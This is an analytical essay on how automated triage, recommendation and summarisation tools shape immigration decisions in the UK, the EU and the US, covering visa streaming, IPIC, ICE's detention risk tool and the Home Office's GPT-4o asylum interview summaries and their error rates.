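Internal guidance from October 2017 listed "previous refusals" and "issue rates" (the share of visas granted) among the standard components of streaming. Using these figures could create a feedback loop. Suppose two nationalities each submit 1,000 applications, and 100 in each group contain a forged document. Officers check every file from the first group and find all 100 forgeries, but check the second group lightly and find 20. The refusal rates are 10 per cent and 2 per cent. If the next year's scores use those rates, the first nationality looks five times as risky and again receives more checks than the second, although the two groups were equally honest.

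Mistaken refusals are also hard to discover. If someone overstays a visa, the Home Office may eventually find out, but it can't observe whether a person it refused would have gone home on time. It can therefore use the data to correct an officer who was too generous more easily than one who was too strict.

Nobody outside the Home Office knows how strong this loop was. The guidance lists the building blocks but not their weights, and Palmiotto notes that the full details of the algorithm remain unknown. Some of the data came from immigration enforcement rather than visa refusals, which would have weakened the loop, but enforcement records also depend on whom officials investigate.

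In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the digital rights group Foxglove challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated by race, contrary to the Equality Act 2010, and that its feedback loops could produce further discriminatory decisions (Neal, 2023, *An inspection of visit visa operations*). The Home Office replied that the tool complied with the Act. British law lets a minister authorise closer scrutiny of some nationalities, and such an authorisation was in force. The Home Office suspended the tool on 6 August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, so no court ruled on either argument.

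Bolt had urged the Home Office to explain the tool more openly, partly to answer critics who believed it led to unfair refusals. In ICIBI's statement on the publication of his 2020 report, he accepted the department's concern that "unscrupulous parties" might exploit greater transparency. That is a reason to withhold the exact weights, but the Home Office could still publish refusal rates by colour rating and nationality.

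### What inspectors found about the replacement

The first replacement counted four facts in an applicant's favour: recent travel to Britain or Ireland or residence in certain European countries, a trip costing no more than a tenth of annual income, two years of employment for the applicant or sponsor, and a planned stay of less than a month. Staff labelled an application "non-complex" if at least three applied, regardless of the applicant's nationality, and "complex" otherwise. Junior officers decided non-complex applications, and more senior officers decided complex ones.

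In October 2021, the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities whose applicants could receive closer examination. The following month it partly automated the sorting with a database called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). Neal's inspectors analysed 41 risk profiles that sent matching applications to the complex route. Each combined nationality with other characteristics, but some were broad. The Home Office justified one of these by noting that about 6 per cent of matching applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa, which means about 94 per cent had not.

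The inspectors could not see how this profile addressed the risk, since it did not require officers to make any particular check. The Home Office replied that sending the applications to a more senior officer "is additional scrutiny". That is a fair description of routing, but it makes it harder to argue that a routing tool has no effect on decisions.

A narrower form of feedback also remains possible. The criteria for the nationality list include asylum claims and refusal rates under the rules on false representations. Such refusals require evidence of deception, so an officer's vague doubts can't inflate them in the same way. But officers find more deception where they look for it. In one week, Croydon's checking team identified 80 to 100 forgeries in applications the system had sent it. Targeted checks can catch real fraud, but they also add to the recorded fraud of whichever nationalities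 officers check most.

Managers and officers told the inspectors that routing no longer influenced decisions, and several officers said they ignored the result. One manager thought the new system fairer because "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue". This contradicts the department's earlier denials, though the Croydon figures show that it exaggerates how often officers refused red files.

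In a sample of 100 applications, the inspectors found no sign of influence in 81 per cent. In the other 19 per cent, officers had written in their notes that they took the route into account, which staff explained as standard wording. This is only moderate evidence of independence. Notes reveal an officer's expectations only if the officer writes them down, and officers may take more care while an inspector is watching. The notes of a finished case also cannot show what a longer or shorter examination would have found.

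Sorting had a much clearer effect on waiting times. Of the visit visa applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, officers resolved about 92 per cent of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50 per cent of the complex ones. For applications that a junior officer had moved from the non-complex to the complex route, the figure was 30 per cent. Everyone paid the same standard fee. A delay can defeat the purpose of a visit even if the officer eventually grants the visa, because a wedding or funeral may be over by then.

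Targets could also discourage officers from correcting an application's route. Junior officers had to decide 40 to 50 applications a day, and files they passed to a senior colleague did not count towards the total. An officer with doubts about a file could therefore fall behind by passing it on.

Reforming the software did not stop offices from sorting people by cruder, unofficial methods, which included some of the most troubling practices. For one nationality, managers found that the prescribed checks created too much work, so they told officers to reach a provisional decision first and send the file to the checking team only if they wanted to grant the visa. Because refusals stood without the checks, the checks could lead to a refusal but could never correct a mistaken one. Another local rule told officers to refer all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, although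 official policy did not require this.

The Home Office was still using CARS for visit visas when ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* examined visa decisions in 2025. Between January 2024 and June 2025, more than 36,000 requests to verify documents for visit visas received no response. Staff sent a reminder after three days and, three days after that, recorded the document as "unable to verify". The officer then decided the application on the remaining evidence. An application given extra scrutiny can therefore end up with an "unable to verify" record that it would not have had after a lighter check, and the applicant may have no way to make a bank reply. The inspectors recommended a review to ensure that daily benchmarks were not harming the quality of decisions.

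### Sorting people for investigation

The Home Office's sham-marriage system sorts couples into green and red, and it can affect them long before anyone decides an immigration application. Palmiotto draws on a book by the legal scholars Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson, who describe officials interrupting weddings to ask about a couple's sex life and raiding homes to see whether partners shared a bed. A genuine couple can't recover the privacy they lose, even if the officials eventually believe them.

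The Home Office has disclosed that its system for identifying possible sham marriages treats an age difference between partners as a risk factor. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, found that couples entered the system when one or both partners came from outside the European Economic Area, so selection starts before the software calculates anything. Officials formally choose whether to investigate couples rated red, but if they seldom investigate couples rated green, they will find most sham marriages among the red couples regardless of how well the risk factors predict them.

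A Dutch system was more like British streaming. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *NRC* reported in 2023 that the Dutch foreign ministry had been profiling short-stay visa applicants since 2015. The system scored applicants using characteristics including nationality, gender and age, and those with high scores faced more intensive checks.

### When software can approve but not refuse

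Some authorities let software approve certain applications and send the rest to a person. This one-sided automation appears to give human attention to the people who need it most. The software issues no refusals, and errors in its approvals favour the applicant.

ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme, follows this design. A hit, which sends the application to an official, can come from EU, Europol or Interpol databases, a watchlist or a set of risk indicators. These indicators describe types of traveller whom the authorities associate with irregular migration, security threats or health risks. Palmiotto expected ETIAS to start in mid-2025, but the EU later moved the launch to the last quarter of 2026. The scheme is therefore either not yet running or too new to have a record of how officials treat hits.

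Norway's automated approvals of family immigration and citizenship applications are also one-sided. According to Canada's immigration department, software can find straightforward visitor visa applicants eligible without an officer's review. An officer still checks whether these applicants are admissible, for instance on security grounds, and assesses the remaining applications in full.

When software approves mostly eligible applicants, the applications left on the manual route are more likely to deserve refusal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants fail to meet the rules. The software approves 800 people, including 5 who should have failed, and leaves 200 files for officials. Of these, 95 deserve refusal. An official who would have refused one file in ten before automation should now refuse nearly half under the same standard. A high refusal rate on the manual route therefore does not prove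 bias.

An official risks counting the same fact twice. If the software held back a file because the applicant has never travelled abroad, the official will see this in the file and give it some weight. An official who also treats the file's arrival on the manual route as a reason for doubt would give that fact too much weight. The reason for a hit also matters. A match with a record of stolen passports calls for a check on the passport, but a match with a general risk profile reveals little about the individual. Officials can weigh these reasons properly only if they know why the software didn't approve the file.

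British officers granted nearly half of the red visit applications, which suggests that a red rating need not lead to refusal. But they also handled the green files, so they regularly saw applications that met the rules. Under one-sided automation, officials may see mostly doubtful files and gradually come to regard doubt as normal. This risk is plausible, but the British evidence can't show how large it is.

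### Locating the decision in a chain of stages

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identify five complications in applying Article 22 of the GDPR to processes with several stages. The British tools show that these complications arise in practice.

Human involvement can be adequate overall but missing for some of the people affected. Croydon's officers clearly exercised judgment on many red files, but this is little evidence that they did so on the thousands of green files that they approved in a few minutes each. An auditor who averaged the two groups would miss the difference in scrutiny.

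It is also unclear whether the decision is the software's choice of colour, the order to make extra checks or the officer's ruling. The SCHUFA judgment later partly answered this by treating a score as a decision when someone else draws strongly on it. A red rating fits that description poorly, since officers granted so many red applications. A green rating fits it better, if officers granted those visas because of the colour rather than the strength of the applications. The judgment might therefore apply more readily to the approvals than to the refusals that prompted the legal challenge.

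Binns and Veale also ask whether a significant effect means one that the process could have or one that it actually has on a particular person. In the sham-marriage system, a red result can lead officials to visit a couple's home, while a green result may change nothing for them. If only actual effects count, the system makes a significant decision about some couples but not others, and the authority can't tell which rules apply until it has the result.

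Automation at an early stage can also rule out some outcomes, whatever a person does afterwards. None of the British colour ratings formally did this, but in practice a green rating could rule out a refusal that depended on a check nobody would make. The effect would be stronger in a system that discarded some applications before an official saw them.

The remaining complication is that focusing on the final step can hide the importance of earlier ones. In her review for Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt considers this perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices available to the person who decides. The inspection of CARS illustrates this. An officer who never looks at the routing result still works with the time, targets and evidence that the route has provided, so asking whether the officer looked at it is sensible but not enough. Binns and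 Veale conclude that courts and regulators will struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations in many realistic cases.

Palmiotto avoids some of this difficulty by sorting tools that assist officials into three categories, based on what their output is for. Automated triage assigns a case to a workflow or caseworker, automated suspicion prompts officials to investigate someone, and automated evidence helps to prove a fact. Under existing law, triage must not discriminate, suspicion must be reasonable and specific to the individual, and people must be able to see and contest the evidence against them. These requirements apply even if a person makes a real decision at the end.

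The categories are harder to apply to whole systems. Palmiotto treats visa streaming mainly as triage, but a red result also led to extra checks, which brings it close to suspicion. CARS combines the two by counting favourable facts to measure complexity and using risk profiles to pick out people for closer examination. The sham-marriage system starts with suspicion and can later supply evidence, because a caseworker can see the risk result if the couple apply for permanent residence. Palmiotto accepts such overlaps and recommends examining each use separately. Her taxonomy can then identify the relevant legal protections, but it does not measure how much a tool influences decisions, so a tool that officers ignore could belong to the same category as one they always follow.

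The label also affects how seriously an authority takes the risk. The European Commission has described automated case management as low-risk because officials could redirect a wrongly assigned file by hand. That is reasonable for software that matches an application to a caseworker's experience, if officials have the time and incentive to correct its mistakes. But the Home Office also uses the word "triage" for its sham-marriage system, and redirecting a file doesn't help a couple after officials have searched their home.

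## What happens when software recommends the outcome?

Some enforcement tools not only choose a queue but also recommend an action in a particular person's case. How freely an official can accept or reject the recommendation depends on how much work each response takes and on which actions the software can recommend. Documents about IPIC, a British tool, describe the work involved in accepting and rejecting its recommendations. In the United States, the immigration enforcement agency removed one of the recommendations its detention software could make, which let researchers compare officers' decisions before and after.

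### A case in IPIC

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to search the records of people in the immigration system and recommend cases for enforcement staff to act on. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training materials and other internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The documents indicate that IPIC processes data on detention, health and vulnerabilities, as well as data from the GPS tags that some people must wear while on immigration bail.

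A recommendation starts with a "business rule", which includes or excludes records according to set conditions. A hypothetical rule might select people whose appeals have failed and who hold a valid passport, and recommend that a caseworker consider returning them to their home country. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner that each rule searches the widest possible pool of records, managers can narrow the results to suit operational priorities, and the tool lists the remaining cases in order of priority, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024).

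The caseworker opens a recommended case and should check the person's other records before responding. They can then accept the recommendation if the proposed action is appropriate, reject it if it isn't, or put it on hold. An accepted action isn't carried out until the caseworker enters it in the Home Office's main casework systems.

Checking other records matters most when the data behind a recommendation is wrong or out of date. Suppose IPIC recommends a man for return because his appeal failed, but another system holds a recent letter from his solicitor with new medical evidence. A caseworker who finds the letter can reject the recommendation or put it on hold, while one who looks only at the IPIC screen will probably accept it. Such errors are realistic, given that Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which Home Office records listed people with the wrong name, photograph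 or immigration status.

### Why rejecting takes more work

Caseworkers have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Privacy International argues that this pushes officials to accept recommendations, especially when they face demanding targets and a backlog. If each explanation takes three minutes, a caseworker who rejects 20 recommendations in a day spends an hour explaining them. *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say* (Booth, 2024, *The Guardian*) reports the same criticism from campaigners, who feared that the tool could make it too easy to rubber-stamp life-changing decisions.

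The Home Office replied that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. That rules out an acceptance quota, but a target for the number of cases handled would have a similar effect, because caseworkers could meet it faster by accepting recommendations. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets" but does not say what they measure.

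The difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation may also be smaller than it looks on the IPIC screen. A caseworker who accepts has to enter the action in another system, which may take longer than explaining a rejection. Entering it could give them a second chance to notice a mistake, or it could just mean copying a few details across. But caseworkers have to give a reason only when they disagree with the software.

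It is sensible to ask staff why they reject a recommendation, because their explanations could show the Home Office that a rule is picking out the wrong people or using stale data. But if it collects reasons only for rejections, it learns little about why other staff accepted recommendations, and someone who later reviews an accepted case may be unable to tell whether the caseworker opened the other records. Even a written reason may reveal little, as with the stock paragraphs in Croydon's visa files.

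Caseworkers can also change a rejection for longer than an acceptance. Privacy International sees this as another pressure to accept, but that is doubtful, because caseworkers might prefer the choice that is easier to undo. A stronger objection is that staff have less time to withdraw their approval of an enforcement action they wrongly accepted than to revive one they wrongly rejected. How much this matters depends on whether they can still stop an accepted action in the main casework system.

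### Is IPIC only a workflow tool?

The Home Office maintains that IPIC is "not an automated decision-making tool". Staff write its rules, so it does not learn from past cases, and a person reviews every recommendation before any decision that would affect a migrant. On this account, the tool finds the next suitable record for caseworkers and leaves the decisions to them.

The Home Office has described the output in two ways. In its later correspondence with the ICO, it said that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should prioritise. In its background explanation, it said that a rule recommends a possible next immigration action to consider, and that accepting the recommendation means the action is appropriate. The second description goes beyond organising work by urgency, because a proposal to consider a specific action against a specific person also suggests what should happen to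 them, even without a score or a finding that they broke a rule.

An official can follow a simple human-written rule as uncritically as a complex trained model, although the rule is easier to inspect and the official can in principle explain exactly why a case appeared. The Home Office also says that the tool does no profiling, but the lack of a trained model doesn't show this, because handwritten rules can profile people too. Outsiders cannot tell whether IPIC's rules do so without seeing them.

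It is also unclear which decisions the tool affects. The Home Office told a requester that it did not use IPIC for visa or permission-to-stay applications, removal directions, granting immigration bail or setting bail conditions. But Privacy International found that the training materials refer to recommendations about EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and returns.

Both accounts could be literally true. IPIC might recommend that a caseworker consider someone for return, and an official might then separately issue removal directions, the formal instructions for the journey. It might also flag someone's bail conditions for review without proposing new ones. The Home Office said that many immigration processes fell outside the requester's list, and that it had answered only the question asked. If this explanation is right, the denial is weak evidence about how much IPIC affects removals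 or bail, because people whose cases the tool never selects may face those decisions much later or not at all.

Caseworkers may also find it hard to notice cases the tool omits, since they can only reject cases that appear on its list. Being left off the list could spare one person enforcement action and leave another waiting months for their case to conclude.

### The dispute over disclosure

In October 2023, the requester asked for details of IPIC, including caseworkers' training materials and the information they see with each recommendation. The Home Office at first withheld both. It released redacted user guides on 1 October 2024, after the requester complained to the ICO and the ICO issued a formal notice requiring a response.

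The remaining argument was about whether people could use the redacted passages to avoid enforcement. According to the Home Office, someone who knew how the tool ranked cases could make sure theirs received a very low priority. The requester answered that people can know what a tool recommends without knowing how it reaches the recommendation. To manipulate the result, they would need to know the factors and their weights, and be able to control those factors.

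The requester was right about the general list of actions IPIC can recommend, since knowing that the tool recommends returns would not help anyone avoid one. The Home Office had a better case for withholding the filters. It said they could reveal unannounced operations and the groups it planned to prioritise, which could help even someone who knew nothing about the weights.

On 11 November 2024 the ICO upheld all the remaining redactions. It needed to find only that disclosure "would be likely" to prejudice immigration control and that the public interest favoured withholding the material. It also accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, including the claims that the tool makes no automated decisions and does no profiling. The ruling carries limited weight on those claims because the regulator, although it had read the unredacted guides, was deciding an access-to-information dispute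 and did not test how caseworkers use the tool.

The central question remains open because neither Privacy International's analysis nor the regulator's notice reports how often caseworkers accept recommendations, how long they spend on each one, or how often they open the other records. The Home Office said that it checks its data and business rules every year by sampling data from a feature or a rule. This check could find a faulty rule, but as described it would not show whether caseworkers had reviewed cases properly.

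People affected by the tool are poorly placed to supply the missing evidence. In *The Computer Says So*, Schwarzmann (2024), a lawyer for migrants, writes that Home Office policies increasingly mention automated recommendations, yet none of her clients had received notice of their use. She also proposes replacing "human in the loop" with "chain of decision-making", to reflect human involvement at every stage. Her term suits IPIC, where some staff write the rules, managers choose the filters, and a caseworker is responsible only for the last step.

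Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the regulator on 18 August 2025, makes a more direct challenge, arguing that the Home Office's use of migrants' data is unlawful. It covers IPIC and a second system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. Computer Weekly reported that the 94-page legal submission could lead to a ban on unlawful uses of the tools.

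### The American detention tool

Outcome data, which is missing for IPIC, is available for a system in the United States. The enforcement agency ICE introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in 2013 to help officers decide whom to detain during deportation proceedings. The law requires detention for some people, including many with certain criminal convictions. Officers could detain others, release them on bond or release them under conditions. They had to consider whether the person would endanger others or miss hearings.

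Noferi and Koulish, in *The Immigration Detention Risk Assessment* (2014), reconstructed the method from documents ICE released under freedom of information law. An officer interviewed the person, searched databases and entered the answers. The software first recorded special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness or pregnancy, and whether the law required detention. It then rated the danger to the public, using facts such as criminal history, and the risk of flight, using facts such as family ties, a stable address and earlier failures to appear.

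Each rating was low, medium or high. The software generally recommended release for low ratings and detention for high ones, and it referred some cases in between to a supervisor without recommending either. The ICE officer could depart from the recommendation, and a supervisor reviewed the officer's choice and could change it.

In 2017 ICE removed "release" from its software's possible recommendations, as Reuters reported the following year. The software still collected the same kinds of facts, but it could now only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, even for a person with a fixed address, family nearby and no criminal record. Officers could still release that person, because the change did not alter the statute that gave them discretion.

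### What happened to releases

The legal scholar David Hausman measured the effect in *The Danger of Rigged Algorithms* using a regression discontinuity design, comparing decisions made just before the change with those made just after it. The people ICE arrested in those two periods should be much alike, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the dividing date probably comes from something that happened then.

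Releases fell by about half, from around 10 per cent of all decisions to around 5 per cent. This overall drop understates the effect on the people whose recommendation changed, because the old software would have recommended detention for many others anyway. Suppose it would have recommended release for 100 people in every 1,000. If officers detained 50 of those 100 because that recommendation was gone, the release rate would fall by 50 percentage points within the group but only five overall.

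Hausman also found that officers followed recommendations of detention at almost the same rate as before. This is surprising, because those recommendations had become less informative. They had previously distinguished riskier people from safer ones, but once the software could no longer recommend release, it might recommend detention for someone for whom the old version would have recommended release. Officers who weighed the advice by its quality should have started to disregard it more often.

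After 2017, an officer who wanted to release someone had to disagree with the software, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who did so. A second human reviewer is usually supposed to catch errors, but here supervisors' decisions reinforced the software's new bias towards detention.

The change resembles the test of reversing the mark in the visa officer's file. ICE altered the recommendation, officers with the same legal powers considered similar people, and many of the outcomes changed. The recommendation made the difference between detention and release for a substantial group, but it was not final in every case. Officers still released about 5 per cent of people after the software stopped recommending release for anyone.

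### Could a change of policy explain the drop?

Officers may instead have detained more people because the new administration wanted them to. President Trump signed executive orders on immigration enforcement in January 2017, and the department issued memoranda in February to carry them out. These directives expanded the groups that officers should target and called for more detention. Any comparison of 2016 with 2018 would mix their effects with those of the software.

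Hausman relies mainly on timing to separate the effect of the software from that of the written policy. The orders and memoranda had been in force for months when ICE changed the software, yet the release rate was still around 10 per cent just before the change. If officers had been adapting gradually to the new policy, the rate should have drifted down, but it dropped suddenly when the software changed. This suggests that the written policy alone did not cause the drop.

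This does not rule out the possibility that managers told officers to stop releasing people when the software was updated. The comparison would then attribute the effect of that instruction to the software. Officers could also have taken the removal of the "release" option as an instruction, concluding that headquarters disapproved of release without believing that the people in custody had become more dangerous. Supervisors' greater readiness to overrule releases fits this explanation well.

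The study therefore gives strong evidence that the change affected outcomes, but weaker evidence about why. Officers may have trusted the software's assessment of risk, or they may have taken its recommendation as a sign of what their employer wanted. The difference matters for reform because better training in the limits of risk scores might help an officer who trusts them too much, but would do little for one who expects a supervisor to reverse every release.

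Policy and software also partly overlapped as causes. In *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish argue that ICE repeatedly adjusted the assessment to suit its enforcement aims, using the software to put its policy into effect. Changing the settings can have much the same effect as a memorandum telling officers to detain low-risk people. An official who issues such a memorandum has to defend the policy openly, but after a change in the settings, each file still records an individual assessment and a decision by a named officer.

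### The New York case

The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE's New York field office in February 2020. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, they alleged that the office had an unwritten policy of refusing release to nearly everyone it arrested, although the law required an individual decision. The office released about 47 per cent of the people the assessment rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and 3 per cent between June 2017 and September 2019, according to ICE data that the lawyers had obtained.

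The fall is much steeper than the one in Hausman's study, but Hausman counted all decisions across the country close to the date of the change, while the New York figures cover only low-risk people in one office over several years. ICE changed the software nationwide, so if low-risk people elsewhere kept a better chance of release, local instructions or habits must explain part of New York's decline. The multi-year New York averages also can't show whether releases stopped at once or dwindled as managers tightened their practice.

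An agency might say its release rate fell because it had begun to arrest more dangerous people, but that would not easily explain why releases collapsed among people its own assessment still rated as low risk.

In spring 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed. He issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, ordering the field office to stop applying the no-release policy and to decide each case individually. The order covered the office's practice as a whole, so he did not have to determine how much of the decline came from the software and how much from managers. The disappearance of the release recommendation was part of the evidence that officers had stopped making individual decisions.

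Detained people could also ask an immigration judge, who did not work for ICE, to release them on bond. But the hearing came only after they had spent time in detention, and someone released after several weeks might already have lost a job or a home.

The law became the main obstacle to release in 2025. In July, ICE took the position that people who had entered the country without inspection were subject to mandatory detention, even if they had lived in the United States for years. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which sets precedents for immigration judges, endorsed this reading in September in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*, although many federal district judges rejected it. Under ICE's reading, officers have no general discretion to release these people on bond, so bringing back the old recommendation would not restore that discretion.

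## What happens when software prepares the evidence an official reads?

An official may decide a case without a software recommendation and still depend on software for the facts. Some programs choose which facts the official reads, for instance by condensing an interview into a summary. Others produce a fact that the official cannot establish alone, such as a fingerprint match or an estimate of where an applicant's dialect comes from. These officials receive no advice to accept or reject, so acceptance figures like those missing for IPIC would reveal little about the software's influence.

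The Home Office uses two such tools in asylum work. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises applicants' interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat tool that answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in an applicant's home country, using the department's own country notes. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group in October 2026, both run on GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Because the model writes new text rather than only retrieving passages, it can reword a fact or leave it out.

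### The pilots of 2024

An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes tests of whether summaries would help. ACS ran in two asylum offices for eight weeks from May 2024, with 60 caseworkers using it and 15 working without it, and again from September, with 45 using it and 15 working without it. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. APS ran in two other offices from October to December, where 50 caseworkers with the tool logged 270 cases and 30 without it logged 214.

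Caseworkers who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case, roughly 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The government then announced that AI could save "up to an hour per case", as EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* reported. The two savings add up to an hour, but the pilots tested the tools in different offices. The Home Office chose those offices because they were available, and the caseworkers recorded their own times, so the figures are only a rough guide.

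The figures on caseworkers' confidence come from very few people. Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey after the first ACS phase, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, 42 per cent said it gave the right amount of information, and 23 per cent, which would be six people, were not fully confident in it. Only six people answered after the second phase, and the evaluation left out their responses. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by another outlet, Context, that half of the caseworkers who tested ACS said it gave them incorrect information. That figure is not in the published evaluation. Of the 39 people who answered the APS survey, 79 per cent were confident that the tool's answers accurately represented the country notes and 5 per cent were not.

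Technical specialists read each summary before a caseworker saw it. They withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases as usual. The rest of the pilot therefore tested only summaries that had passed this check. Reviewers who sampled the finished decisions upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that ACS had not affected quality. That may be true of the screened summaries, but the pilot could not show what caseworkers do with a defective one.

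The evaluation also reports that none of the 11 caseworkers interviewed about ACS felt that it had influenced their decisions. They could not have known whether a missing fact had influenced them. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) argues that a proper test of quality would measure whether the tools correctly identified the material facts. This is better than comparing how many decisions reviewers upheld, because a sampled decision can look well reasoned on the facts it mentions. Outsiders cannot easily run this test. In June 2026 the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allowed the department to withhold requested information about the pilot evaluation.

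### Where the saved minutes come from

The Home Office gave APS to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and began using ACS on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister then responsible told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that caseworkers must read all the evidence specific to an applicant before deciding the claim.

According to the legal opinion, it is hard to see how the summaries save time if a caseworker must go through the whole transcript to confirm that each one is accurate. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a post on his blog, Illingworth (2026) goes further and argues that a summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record.

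Illingworth's version is too strong. People read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that oriented them to the claim. Forty-nine minutes is also enough time to read a 50-page transcript, at about a minute a page. But the average would be the same if some caseworkers read everything and others skipped half, and the evaluation does not report which pages anyone read.

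It is also unclear whether the tools kept saving time after the rollout. Open Rights Group found that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Changes in staffing or the mix of cases could explain both figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed decisions down.

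### A detail that the summary omits

Suppose an applicant says that police in his country arrested him at a demonstration and released him after two days. On page 31 of the transcript, he adds that officers came to his brother's house a month after he fled and asked for him by name. The software's summary is accurate about the demonstration, the arrest and the release, but it omits the visit to his brother. The caseworker concludes that the police lost interest in the man after releasing him, and she refuses the claim.

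She would probably notice the gap if she had interviewed him herself the week before. When the borders inspectorate surveyed caseworkers in July 2025, 73 per cent said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the same person conducts the interview and makes the decision, according to the chief inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026). She would also notice if she read the whole transcript attentively, or if a letter from the man's solicitor mentioned the visit and she wondered why the summary did not.

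She could easily miss it if a colleague had done the interview months earlier. This is realistic, since Tuckett reports that caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42 per cent a year, typically after about 11 months. If she uses the summary to decide which passages to reread, she will look up the arrest and the release but have no reason to turn to page 31. She may still reason soundly from the facts she has read.

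The summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to reduce technical complexity, and the evaluation said they could revisit the choice. References would help the official catch a false statement, because she could check it against the transcript. They would help less with an omission, since a missing sentence has no reference to follow. The legal opinion suggests labelling or indexing the transcript instead. An entry such as "police visit to brother, page 31" would at least lead her to the applicant's own words, though an index can also have gaps.

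False statements are easier to notice than omissions, but they can make an applicant seem inconsistent. If the summary gave the wrong month for the arrest, the caseworker might see that it conflicted with the man's written statement and conclude that he had changed his story. She would have to check the transcript to discover that the software had made the error.

Research cited in the legal opinion gives some reason to expect such omissions. It shows that language models can neglect the middle of a long text and that they struggle with ambiguity and with what a speaker implies. Those studies did not examine ACS, so they are a reason to test it for such errors but don't indicate how often it makes them.

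The applicant would spot the missing visit at once, but *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries. A quality reviewer who read the full transcript might also notice the omission, but Tuckett reports that the Home Office had lowered its target for routine checks from 3.5 per cent of decisions to 2 per cent.

APS can also leave things out. A caseworker might ask whether a member of some minority could live safely in the capital and get an answer that omits an exception for people with a political record. She can check this answer more easily than an ACS summary. Caseworkers in the pilot said that APS gave sufficient information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, and the Home Office says caseworkers must open the full country note before deciding. The legal opinion assumed that APS, like ACS, gave no references,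 but the evaluation contradicts this. An applicant's solicitor can also read the published notes and point out the exception, whereas the ACS summary stays inside the department.

### What the 45 failures were

Open Rights Group reports that ACS has a higher error rate in use than it had in the pilot. Its figures come from the Home Office's answers to freedom of information requests. Between April and July 2026, specialist staff checked 203 summaries. Illingworth, who read some of the disclosed material, gives the results as 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or were flagged, and 30 of them failed it.

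The organisation divides both failure counts by 203 to get 22 per cent and 15 per cent. The two percentages describe the same batch, so they should not be added together. If the 56 summaries included all 45 original failures, at least 19 of those failed twice, because the other 11 summaries can account for at most 11 of the 30 failures in the second review. It is unclear whether the second review was meant to correct the first, and so which percentage is the better estimate.

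In September 2026 the Home Office explained that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency with the interview. Relevance, one of the marking form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low relevance score cannot by itself make a summary fail. The summary that omitted the police visit might therefore pass, although a reviewer could still fail it by deciding that the gap makes it useless for orientation.

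| Check | Summaries examined | Ground for failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, before caseworkers saw them | All those produced | Inaccurate or missing information | 9% withdrawn |
| Live use, first review | 203 | Not useful for orientation, or low consistency | 45 failed (22%) |
| Live use, second review | 56 of the 203 | Not separately explained | 30 failed (15% of the 203) |

An accurate summary could fail for being unhelpful, and one with a serious omission could pass, so the 22 per cent is neither the share of summaries with a false statement nor the share that omitted something important. Because the pilot failed summaries on different grounds, the rise from 9 per cent does not prove that the tool got worse. If staff chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate at first review would probably lie between about 17 and 28 per cent. Even 17 per cent would be a poor result for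 summaries meant to orient the person deciding an asylum claim.

### Whether 203 summaries are 0.3 per cent

On its web page, Open Rights Group describes the 203 as 0.3 per cent of the "total generated summaries" between April and July. EIN's account of the full report accurately describes them as about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases processed in that period, not of summaries. Illingworth got the 70,000 by multiplying the average number of cases the Home Office handles each month, 17,515, by four. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced.

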